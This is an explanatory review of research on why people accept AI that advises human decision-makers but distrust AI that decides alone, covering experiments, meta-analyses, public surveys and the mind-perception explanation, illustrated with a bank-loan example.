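# Why people accept AI advice but distrust AI that decides alone

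## Machines that advise and machines that decide

Computers take part in decisions about people in two ways. A decision aid gives non-binding advice to a human, who makes the decision. For example, a program marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a radiologist says whether it is cancer. A fully automated decision takes effect without a human judging the case. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people respond to each, in medicine, courts, hiring, lending and public services. Many people who welcome the advice object to the automated decision, even when both come from the same software. Researchers disagree about how large this difference is, and they disagree much more about what causes it.

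In a 2018 experiment reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray gave 100 people a short story about a child who might have surgery that could save him from paralysis but could also kill him. Participants chose who should decide whether to operate: a computer system called HealthComp, a Dr. Jones, or Dr. Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. Four people chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with the recommendation. In total, 96 wanted a human to decide, and 68 wanted the computer to play some part.

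Bigman and Gray put little weight on this study, the seventh of nine in a paper mostly about whether people see machines as having minds. They call it "relatively inconclusive" and say they report it for the sake of openness. Because only 100 people took part, the observed 64 percent could reflect a true share of anywhere from about 55 to 73 percent from sampling error alone. The significance test compared the answers with an even three-way split, so it shows only that people did not choose at random. The participants came from an online pool in the United States and Canada and judged a case involving a stranger's child.

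A bigger worry is the choice participants were given. The mixed option sits between the other two and looks like a safe compromise. It also seems to have no downside, since Dr. Jones keeps all his authority and gains a second opinion, and participants learned nothing about how often either he or HealthComp was right. It is not surprising that most people chose it. It is harder to explain why 32 participants, about a third of the sample, turned it down. For them, even the advice was too much, or at least not worth having.

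Later medical research is split on whether patients prefer a doctor who uses AI to a doctor alone, though it agrees more about AI that decides alone. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, covers nine studies of patient preferences and finds that most patients wanted a physician who uses AI as support. In one of those studies, 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a physician or an AI alone. But *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* reports that the doctor alone came first on trust, satisfaction and willingness to follow the treatment, the doctor with an AI system second, and the AI alone last. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, surveys and interviews tend to find that patients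 accept AI in a supporting role, while vignette experiments (in which participants judge short written scenarios whose details vary at random) give inconsistent results.

### From advice to full automation

There are arrangements between the two ends that Study 7 did not offer. Suppose that Ines, a baker, asks her bank for a 15,000-euro loan to replace an oven. The bank's software estimates a 12 percent chance that she will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 10 percent, so the software outputs a refusal. Only the loan officer's role changes in the rows below.

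| Arrangement | What happens to the application | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The officer reads the estimate with the rest of the file and decides | Ines gets no answer |
| Approval required | The software drafts a refusal, which the officer must sign before it goes out | Ines gets no answer |
| Veto possible | The software schedules the refusal for the next evening, and the officer can stop it | The bank refuses Ines |
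| No human | The software sends the refusal within seconds | The bank refuses Ines |

Under the advice arrangement, the officer starts from an open question. When the bank requires only her approval, she starts from an answer and needs a reason to depart from it. Both the approval and the veto arrangement put a human in the loop, meaning that a human must approve, or can change, the machine's output before it takes effect. They differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. Under the veto arrangement, a scheduled refusal goes out even if she is ill that day and nobody has judged the case, so the decision is in effect fully automated. Approval can become just as empty if she has three hundred drafts to sign before lunch. What the officer may do under an arrangement can therefore differ greatly from what she does, which complicates legal definitions of an automated decision.

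The idea of such a ladder comes from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles steered by a human operator from a distance. Their scale has ten levels, from the human making every decision to the computer acting without asking and perhaps not even reporting what it did. Near the middle, the level where the computer needs the human's approval is next to the one where it acts unless the human vetoes it. The scale became very influential, but critics objected that a single line from "human" to "computer" makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues therefore separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank can fully automate the gathering and analysis and still leave the choice to its officer.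 Most of the disputes in the following sections are about the third stage, choosing an action.

Researchers now use scales of autonomy with fewer levels for AI assistants. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants could consult an AI advisor, let it draft a message for them to review, let it act on their behalf, or decline its help. The six tasks differed in whether the outcome involved the participant's identity and whether it affected other people.

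### The person who uses the system and the person it judges

A loan decision is about a person, who may care who or what made it, unlike the objects an undersea vehicle picks up. That person is called the decision subject. Here, Ines is the decision subject and the loan officer is the user. One person can be both, as when a driver follows a navigation system, but in courts, hiring and public services they are nearly always different people with different things to lose.

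The phrase "people accept AI advice" hides the difference between people who use the advice and people affected by it. An officer who accepts advice gets help with her work and keeps her authority, while an applicant like Ines only finds out that her bank uses it. Evidence about officers may therefore be a poor guide to how applicants react. In one field experiment, credit officers put in more effort when they expected input from a decision-support system than when they expected it from a human colleague, but this doesn't show how borrowers felt. The participants in Study 7 were onlookers who neither used the advice nor were subject to the decision. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the aversion could be weaker or stronger in people with a personal stake in the outcome.

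The main terms also mean different things for the officer and Ines. Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. The officer trusts the software if she is willing to stake the bank's money and her own record on its estimate, and Ines trusts it if she is willing to let it decide whether she gets her oven. Reliance is following the software's output, with or without trusting it. An officer short of time may follow estimates she doubts, and an officer who trusts the software may still have to check everything because the bank requires it. A study that measures how often officers follow the software therefore doesn't measure their trust in it. In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley treated trust as one influence on whether people use a machine, alongside mental workload and risk, and called overreliance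 "misuse".

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand, so more trust is not always better. If the software predicts well for people on a salary and badly for bakers whose income varies by season, the officer should trust it less with Ines than with a schoolteacher. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The officer would show this bias by refusing Ines on the software's advice even though her file contains a letter showing that she has already paid off the debt that raised her estimate.

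Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and face consequences for it. Someone is accountable to Ines if she can find out who refused her, get reasons, and see that person or the bank face consequences when the reasons were bad.

Procedural fairness concerns how the bank reached its decision, including whether Ines could explain her seasonal income, whether the bank applied the same rule to the next applicant, and whether she can appeal. Distributive fairness concerns who gets the loans. A bank can listen to every baker in town and then lend to almost none of them, or listen to nobody and spread its loans quite evenly. People who object to an automated refusal may have either kind of fairness in mind, and researchers cannot tell which from a questionnaire that asks only whether the decision was "fair".

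### Seventy years of comparing people with formulas

Psychologists studied whether machines would make better decisions long before anyone studied whether people would accept those decisions. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 facts about each man's crime, sentence and history were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged parolees' prospects. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

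The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed the roughly twenty studies then available that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula did as well as the expert or better in essentially all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies on subjects including diagnosis, success in training, violence and parole. It counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60 percent correct against 50. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The 8 studies that favored the experts had nothing obvious in common, and in most of the 136 the expert had more information than the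 formula.

Professionals mostly went on as before. Grove and Meehl often heard the reply that there was no need to choose, because a sensible clinician uses both methods. They thought this was an evasion. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school has to choose between the two predictions, because it cannot both admit and reject him.

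The 64 people in Study 7 who chose Dr. Jones with HealthComp's recommendation did not have to say whose judgment should count if the two disagreed. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* reports a hospital questionnaire that asked 229 patients this question about a physician and an AI. Of these, 153 chose the physician's diagnosis, six chose the AI's, 56 were undecided, and the rest gave no answer. Most of these patients would therefore let the AI advise but have the physician overrule it in the very cases where its advice could make a difference. Grove and Meehl's evidence suggests that this is often the wrong choice, but their 136 studies measured only accuracy, not whether Ines would accept the formula's verdict or whether she should.

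Later experiments on acceptance seemed to contradict each other. Some found algorithm aversion, a less favourable response to an algorithm than to a human doing the same task, while others found the reverse, algorithm appreciation. In *We and It*, a working paper from ETH Zurich, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments from fields ranging from marketing to aeronautics and proposed reconciling the findings by looking at who had the authority to decide. Aversion appeared mostly where participants had to choose between a human and a machine as the decision-maker. Where a human kept the decision and the machine only supported it, aversion shrank or turned into appreciation, and people often relied on the machine too much. The journal version (Chugunova and Sele, 2022) covered 138 experiments and reached the same conclusion.

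This is the best general summary of the older evidence, but its support is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Chugunova and Sele say that the point about authority rests on relatively few studies. These include Bigman and Gray's Study 7, so citing both papers partly counts the same 100 people twice. The experiments on aversion and appreciation also differ in other ways. In the best-known experiment on aversion, participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes and were choosing between it and their own judgment. In the best-known one on appreciation, they had seen no mistakes, and the alternative was usually another person. Either difference could produce the pattern even if authority had no effect.

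Research that holds the machine fixed and changes only the human's role would settle the question, but in 2020 Chugunova and Sele found almost none. They also left open whether people would be satisfied if a human were involved in name only. Researchers have begun to ask about the human's role directly in surveys. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), respondents rated how acceptable an AI's decision would be and chose the degree of human control they thought best.

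### Five explanations and a test

In all four arrangements of Ines's case, the software, the data and the 12 percent are the same, and very often the refusal is too. If people still respond differently when the officer has the final say, we have to identify what her final say adds to explain why.

One answer is that the officer has a mind, and judging a person takes someone who can think and feel. Defenders of this view have to explain why a mind at the final step is enough when software has done most of the judging. Another answer is that the officer can be held responsible for the refusal. Without her there may be a responsibility gap, a harm caused by a machine for which no human can justly be held responsible. But it is not obvious why the bank, which chose the software and set the limit, could not be held responsible instead.

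A third explanation is that an officer can listen to Ines and make an exception, while software usually does neither. That fits a branch where officers meet applicants better than one where they only read files. Another possible explanation is that people want to keep control. This explains the officer's attitude well, because the officer's control is at stake, but it fits Ines less well unless she thinks a human is easier to sway, since she controls nothing in any of the four arrangements.

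The last explanation is that people want correct decisions and expect the officer to catch the software's mistakes. If so, their preference for a human should fade once they learn that the software does better alone. Grove and Meehl's count suggests that software often will do better alone, so the explanation must also cover why people expect the officer's check to help.

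## How strong the preference is and whether it is fading

All five explanations assume that people respond worse to software that decides than to software that advises. In 2025 two research teams published estimates of that difference, each based on hundreds of experimental results. Both used meta-analysis, which converts the results of separate studies to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to more precise results.

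### Putting experiments on one scale

One experiment may ask for trust on a scale from 1 to 7, while another counts how many people hand a task to the software. Researchers make such results comparable with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation:

d = (average for the AI − average for the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the two groups have different standard deviations, researchers combine them by squaring both, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A negative d means people responded worse to the AI.

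Suppose one group of bank customers rates a loan officer's decision at 6.0 out of 10 on average, another group rates the same decision by software at 5.7, and the standard deviation in both groups is 2. Then d is the difference of −0.3 divided by 2, or −0.15. If both sets of ratings follow normal distributions with equal spread, a randomly chosen rating of the software is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the officer with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This probability would be 50 percent if people made no distinction between the two. It is about 46 percent for d = −0.15 and about 36 percent for d = −0.50.

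The 46 percent comes from comparing ratings by different people, so it is not the share of people who prefer the software. A small d is possible even when nearly everyone prefers the officer. If every customer rated the officer exactly 0.3 points above the software, d would still be −0.15, but all of them would choose the officer.

### The gap between advising and acting

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from 136 studies with 119,358 participants, all comparing responses to an AI with responses to a human doing the same task. Many studies supplied several results, which tend to resemble each other, so the statistical model separated variation within studies from variation between them. This kept a study with ten questions from counting almost as much as ten studies. The average d was −0.150, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.220 to −0.080.

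This average describes few of the individual experiments well. The results ran from −2.04 to 1.53, and at least a quarter of them favoured the AI. Li and colleagues attribute 93 percent of the variation to real differences between studies rather than to chance. (Qin and colleagues, in another meta-analysis, look for the source of such differences in how capable the AI seems and whether people want personal treatment.)

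One difference was whether the AI acted or advised. Li and colleagues labelled an AI "performative" if it carried out actions with little or no human intervention, and "advisory" if it gave non-binding advice. The pool had 153 results for performative AI and 134 for advisory AI, so the comparison is well balanced. Acceptance was 0.335 lower when the AI acted than when it advised (p < .001). Li and colleagues say this makes advisory AI "9.36% more likely to be accepted", which is misleading. Under the formula above, 0.335 moves a 50 percent chance to about 59 percent, but this does not directly measure how many more people would accept the AI.

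The 0.335 is also a difference between two differences. Li and colleagues compared an advising AI with a human adviser, and an acting AI with a human who acts. Their result means that the gap between AI and human is wider for acting than for advising. In most of these experiments, nobody had to compare software that advises an officer with software that refuses an applicant by itself, the two arrangements Ines might face at her bank.

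No one assigned the AI's role at random across the pooled experiments. If one team tested an advising AI on sales forecasts and another tested an acting AI on medical treatment, the gap could come from the subject matter. Li and colleagues tried to account for this by including 22 features of the experiments in their model, such as whether the task was a moral one and whether participants could earn extra money. The estimate for the AI's role was −0.171 with no other feature in the model, −0.216 with the AI's other features and −0.335 with everything. This near doubling suggests that the experiments with an acting AI tended to have other features that made people friendlier to it. An unrecorded feature, such as whether participants imagined using the AI or being judged by it, could move the estimate again in either direction. Randomly assigning the AI's role within one experiment would balance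 even the features nobody thought of.

Another result makes it harder to apply the 0.335 to courts and hospitals. When Li and colleagues split the sample, the AI's role made more difference in consumer tasks, such as choosing products, than in professional ones, such as court decisions. Most of the AI features they studied seemed to matter only to consumers. The preference for AI that advises over AI that acts may therefore be weakest in the fields where people are supposed to care most about the difference, perhaps because they also dislike AI advice there.

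Li and colleagues separately measured "human involvement" and found no significant effect (0.048, p = .596). This measure records how much *users* took part while the AI worked, from supplying data to adjusting its operation, so it doesn't test whether people care about having a human in the loop. If Ines spent half an hour answering a chatbot's questions about her bakery, her involvement would be high even if no officer ever saw her application. Li and colleagues also expected involvement to have two opposite effects, which may have cancelled out, because taking part gives users a feeling of control but takes effort. Only 44 of the 287 results had high involvement, and the standard error is compatible with an effect anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.23.

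The other team analysed a different set of results and reached a similar answer on the AI's role. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) reports an average d of −0.21 across 440 results from 76,142 participants. The team's published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives separate estimates by autonomy and by field. The odds in the last column come from the formula above.

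| Group of results | Number of results | d | Chance that a random AI rating is the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 | 42% |
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 | 47% |
| Healthcare | 55 | −0.19 | 45% |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 | 43% |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 | 39% |
| Legal and public safety | 28 | −0.45 | 38% |

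With limited autonomy, the aversion is too small to distinguish from zero. A rough calculation from Li and colleagues' figures nearly agrees. With each of their results counted equally, the model with no other features would imply about −0.06 for an AI that advises and −0.23 for one that acts. This agreement is encouraging, but the two pools probably share many experiments, and Zehnle and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, compared autonomy between studies.

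### Surveys of the public

The estimates above come mostly from online panels and student samples. Surveys of the general population suggest a much stronger preference for humans. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of which involved a serious risk. In every country, a strong majority chose the human.

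Some respondents also read a short description of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both. Reading about the expertise raised the share who chose the human by three percentage points, and reading about the data lowered it by eleven. Respondents who read both were eight points less likely to choose the human than those who read neither. Most respondents still chose the human after reading about the data, but those who had had good experiences with algorithms tended to favour the algorithm.

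However, earlier preliminary work by two of the same researchers, *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), found that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. The earlier samples were not nationally representative, and the later decisions were mostly about serious risks, so the difference between the two results does not show that aversion rose between 2023 and 2025.

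Stakes seem to matter. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, asked consumers whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to decide an outcome that affected them. According to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, about 4,000 people each considered one of four outcomes: a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a sizeable fine. Their preference for a human grew as the stakes rose. They also tended to stay with whichever decider the survey gave them at the start, so a questionnaire's layout can contribute to the preference it measures.

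None of these surveys offered a human with an AI adviser as the main alternative. They measure how people choose between a human decider and an AI one, so someone who would be happy with an officer advised by AI has to pick the human.

A Hungarian survey experiment came closer to comparing AI that advises with AI that decides alone. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, randomly assigned 2,100 people to read about decisions made with human involvement or automated by AI. The decisions concerned medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and investment. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more, except in investment, where there was no difference. The preference was weaker among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities.

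Because the assignment was random, the kinds of people or tasks involved cannot explain the result, though they might explain the results of the meta-analyses. But Orbán and Stefkovics describe decisions in the machine condition both as "supported by" automated decision-making and as "made by" it, which blurs the difference between software that advises and software that decides. The experiment therefore shows that human involvement raises trust, but not whether participants objected to software having the final say or to software having any part at all.

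In the public sector, people's acceptance of an automated system may depend as much on what happens after its output as on the output itself. For *Automation scenarios* (2024), a polling company surveyed 4,501 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden in late 2021. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about automated systems from 1 to 4, so 2.5 is neutral. A system that scored job seekers with a 20-item questionnaire and assigned their training and support got average ratings between 2.27 and 2.47 in the three countries. A system that scored the risk of harm to a child got higher ratings, between 2.79 and 2.90, although it used sensitive facts such as a family's history of drug abuse. A high risk score automatically led to a home visit and an interview with social workers, so people would look at the family before anything more drastic happened. The higher ratings could be due to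 this human review or to most people's desire to protect children, but the scenarios differed in too many ways to separate the two explanations.

The newest American poll did distinguish AI working "on its own" from AI working "with human review". *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports this Pew Research Center survey, which asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 about a series of healthcare tasks. Respondents were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks but largely did not want it to work without human oversight. When both arrangements are counted together, the largest share was open to AI translating for patients and the smallest to AI deciding on insurance claims.

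The figure newspapers are most likely to quote from this poll comes from a different question, on which 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment and 30 percent were comfortable. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) paraphrases the question as how people would feel if their provider "relied on AI" for their diagnosis and treatment. That wording covers both a doctor who reads an AI's suggestion and then decides for herself and a doctor who passes on its verdict without reading it. The 60 percent may include people who object to the second doctor but would be content with the first.

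People can accept an AI assistant and still want to know when it is being used. Another Pew report, Kikuchi's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), found that 72 percent thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care.

### Why surveys and experiments disagree

A strong majority in six countries preferred humans in surveys, while in experiments the AI was rated higher than the human 46 times out of 100. These results differ partly because surveys often force a choice, so a slight preference that nearly everyone shares produces a large majority even though it produces a small d in ratings. If this is right, aversion should also look larger when participants see the human and the AI side by side. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.38 in such studies, compared with −0.19 in studies where each participant saw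 only one. Li and colleagues found no difference, so this part of the evidence is unsettled.

The mix of tasks explains more. The six-country survey was mostly about serious risks, while well over half of Zehnle and colleagues' results came from management, entertainment and lifestyle. Tasks also differ in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications on public attitudes. It reports that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities and to be sceptical of AI that replaces human judgement, but its example of the former is medical diagnosis and its example of the latter is surveillance, which people may dislike for other reasons. Nearly 60 percent of the publications relied on surveys and only about 12 percent on survey experiments, so most of them cannot separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of the field in which it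 works.

People may also be less averse to AI decisions when they have something real at stake. In an experiment covered in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for deciding how much money they earned from a set of tasks. Their own money was at stake, whereas the participants in Bigman and Gray's surgery study were onlookers. Yet once the decisions were made, participants were generally happier with those made by people.

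Zehnle and colleagues claim that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but the estimates in *Descriptive Statistics* for individual features of realism support this only weakly. Aversion was somewhat smaller in studies that measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23) and in studies that paid participants according to their choices (−0.16 against −0.22), but slightly larger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21). None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 21 of the 440 results came from the field. Li and colleagues found higher acceptance where participants had extra incentives but lower acceptance where researchers measured behaviour rather than attitudes, so realism does not seem to have a consistent effect.

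### Whether the aversion is fading

Both meta-analyses found less aversion in newer studies. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rose by 0.020 for each year of publication. At that rate, an average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years. Zehnle and colleagues found a sharper change, from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onward. They conclude that aversion is approaching zero in the most recent years.

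That conclusion fits only some of their measures. From 2020 onward, the average for judgements of the AI's competence and performance was 0.02, effectively zero. The averages for feelings about the AI (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) were still distinguishable from zero. People had apparently come to think the AI about as competent as the human, but they still liked it less and chose it less often. The competence result therefore gives a bank little reason to expect customers to accept automated refusals.

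It is also unclear how much recent AI has contributed to the trend. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's university, says resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. But ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, and the newest studies in the pool came out in 2023, so most of the experiments must have taken place before many participants had used it. Even the newest studies are now about three years old.

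Zehnle and colleagues' published estimates do not split the trend by autonomy or by field, so they don't show whether the decline extends to fully automated decisions about people. About 80 percent of their results involved an AI with extensive autonomy, so the trend can't be only about tools that advise. But an AI can have extensive autonomy over something minor, such as a playlist. Only 43 of the 440 results came from law, public safety and social welfare combined, where aversion was among the strongest. If researchers turned to tasks that provoke less aversion after 2020, the average would have moved towards zero even if nobody had changed their mind about automated decisions in court.

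Newer polls do not show steadily growing acceptance of AI. In the June 2026 Pew survey, Americans were split on whether AI in health and medicine would improve or worsen patients' outcomes, and young adults had become more pessimistic about this since 2022. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* also found that acceptance had fallen. These surveys are consistent with the improved ratings of AI's competence, because a young patient may think the software reads scans as well as a radiologist and still expect hospitals to use it badly.

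## The view that machines lack the mind such decisions need

In studies since 2020, people have rated AI about as competent as a human and still liked it less, so something besides competence may be putting them off. Bigman and Gray think part of the reason is that people believe moral decisions require a complete human mind and see only part of one in a machine.

The argument builds on research into mind perception, which studies the mental capacities people see in others, whether or not those others have them. This research distinguishes agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, from experience, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as compassion, fear and pain. People see some agency in machines, which can play chess, but almost no experience. Psychologists had mostly used perceived experience to explain whom people want to protect from harm. Bigman and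 Gray claim that it also affects whom people allow to make decisions, and they cite Hume, who thought that moral judgement needs sentiment as well as reason.

This would explain why people welcome a machine's advice. Software doesn't need to care what happens to Ines's bakery to estimate that she has a 12 percent chance of failing to repay her loan, and the loan officer who reads the estimate can care about the bakery.

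### Parole, surgery and drone strikes

Bigman and Gray tested the idea on decisions about life, death and prison. In each experiment, one group read about a machine making the decision and another read about a human making it. Participants then rated on a 5-point scale how permissible it was for the machine or human to make such decisions. The table omits the minus sign from d, so a larger number means a stronger preference for the human.

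| Study | Decision | Outcome | Machine | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Parole | Not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Drone strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| 5 | Drone strike on a terrorist | Failure or success | 1.90 | 3.53 | about 1.5 |
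| 6 | Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

Study 5 had 485 participants and the others about 240 each. All the gaps are much larger than the averages of 0.15 and 0.21 in the meta-analyses. With a d of 1.60, a randomly chosen rating of the self-driving car would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the driver only about 13 percent of the time.

Some of this comes from how the experiments described the deciders. Human drivers already make life-and-death choices every day, so calling that impermissible would be odd. The parole study compared a committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives with CompNet, a government supercomputer with no stated knowledge of parole. Participants had just read that victims' emotional testimony was important. Several of the other scenarios described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion".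 That phrase seems to have mattered little, because Bigman and Gray repeated Study 4 without it and still found an effect size (d) of 1.03. Study 6 gave minimal descriptions of both deciders and didn't mention feelings, so its 0.62 is the most credible figure in the table.

In Studies 3 to 6, Bigman and Gray told participants the outcome, to rule out the possibility that people object to machines only because they expect them to decide badly. Stating the outcome does so only in part, because participants rated whether HealthComp, the hospital's computer system, should make "these decisions", in the plural, and one child's recovery is little evidence of how future operations will go.

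### What mediation analysis can prove

In Studies 2 to 6, participants also rated the decider's mind. In the successful surgery, Dr. Jones scored 4.36 out of 5 for agency and 4.03 for experience, while HealthComp scored 2.51 and 1.26. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis, which divides the gap between two groups into parts that run through other variables and a remainder:

gap in approval = (gap in agency × slope for agency) + (gap in experience × slope for experience) + remainder

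Among people who read about the same decider, approval rose by about 0.36 points with each extra point of perceived agency. Multiplying this slope by the 1.85-point gap in agency between Dr. Jones and HealthComp gives about 0.66. The same calculation for experience gives 0.36. (Bigman and Gray's published coefficients are half as large because they coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1.) Subtracting both amounts from the total approval gap of 0.72 points leaves −0.30. Under this model, people who saw equal minds in the two deciders would have approved of HealthComp slightly more than of Dr. Jones.

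In Studies 2 to 5, agency and experience each accounted for a significant part of the gap. In Study 6, only agency clearly mattered, because neither the part for experience nor the remainder of the gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. The remainder varied across studies, from about 40 percent of the gap in the parole study to nothing detectable in Studies 3 and 4.

Bigman and Gray would have had to give up this explanation if people had seen as much mind in HealthComp as in Dr. Jones, or if their ratings of mind had been unrelated to their approval. Neither happened, but that does not show that a perceived lack of mind *causes* the disapproval. Bigman and Gray could randomly assign the decider, but not what participants thought of its mind. Someone who dislikes computers for some other reason may give HealthComp low ratings on every question. Disapproval could also lower the mind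 ratings. In Studies 3 to 6, participants seem to have rated permissibility before mind, so people who had just rejected the machine may have chosen mind ratings to match.

Another problem is that the slope for experience in Study 5 comes almost entirely from people who read about the human officer, Colonel Jones. The slope depends on differences among people who read about the same decider, and nearly everyone gave CompNet the lowest possible score for experience (mean 1.10, standard deviation 0.22). Ratings of the colonel varied much more (standard deviation 0.91), and people who saw more feeling in him approved of him more. The analysis assumes that the same would be true of a machine, which critics of the explanation would dispute.

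### Changing the mind instead of measuring it

A better test is to vary how much mind people see in the machine and measure whether their approval changes too. In Study 8, 240 participants listened to a recording of HealthComp. One group heard an expressionless voice that said it had no emotions, and the other heard an expressive voice that said it had them. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95 but did not significantly raise approval, which went from 2.29 to 2.43.

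Bigman and Gray suggest that two effects cancelled out, with people approving of the machine more because it seemed to feel and less because a feeling machine is unnerving. Their mediation analysis fits this explanation, but the experiment may have been too small. The 0.14-point rise in approval has a margin of error of about 0.28 points either way. Going by the slopes in Studies 3 to 6, an extra 0.81 points of perceived experience should have raised approval by between 0.1 and 0.3 points. An effect of that size could not be reliably distinguished from no effect in Study 8, so the result is not evidence for or against the explanation. Even the expressive HealthComp scored far below the 4 or so that Dr. Jones gets for experience.

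The best causal evidence comes from an experiment about a human decider. Bigman and Gray gave 485 people a drone scenario that described Colonel Jones as high or low in agency (the ability to think and plan) and high or low in experience (the ability to feel). Approval was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience, so people do care whether a decider can think and feel. If the two effects add up, a colonel low in both would score about 2.5, still well above the 1.9 that the computer CompNet got in Study 5. This comparison is rough because it uses two different samples, but it suggests that mind doesn't explain the whole difference in approval between the colonel and the computer. An officer who cannot think or plan well is also a bad officer, so the effect of agency may partly reflect competence.

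Study 9 tested the effect of competence directly. Participants chose whether Dr. Jones or HealthComp should decide about the surgery. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was 75, 72 percent chose HealthComp. HealthComp had no more capacity for feeling in the second case, so for most of these participants better results could outweigh its lack of mind.

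The effect disappeared when 482 other people each rated only one decider. HealthComp got 2.63 with a 95 percent success rate, and Dr. Jones got 2.94 with 75 percent. The higher success rate did not significantly raise Dr. Jones's rating either, although participants had read that doctors average 75 percent. Bigman and Gray take HealthComp's result as a sign of how persistent the aversion is, but people seem to have trouble using a success rate when they rate only one decider, whether it is a machine or a doctor.

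### The worry about being a special case

Patients have a related worry that a machine will treat them as an average case. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) called this "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI is less able than a human to take account of a person's particular characteristics and circumstances. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI supported a human's decision instead of replacing it.

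The result for other patients shows that uniqueness neglect is a different objection from a lack of mind, even though noticing what is special about a patient takes some thought. Bigman and Gray's participants were all judging decisions about strangers and still objected to the machine, so uniqueness neglect cannot explain their results. It may well explain why Ines, who knows how irregular a baker's income is, would want an officer to look at her file.

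The finding on support fits the idea that people accept AI advice, but accounts of the experiment differ on what the AI did. According to the original paper, it supported a human provider's decision. NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, describes an automated provider that offered additional input from a physician. In the loan example, the first arrangement is like an officer reading the software's estimate, and the second is like an officer checking a refusal the software has already drafted.

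People may not examine the doctor as critically as the AI. In their review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) point out that patients who prefer a doctor because they expect one to consider their individual circumstances do not examine how well doctors actually do this.

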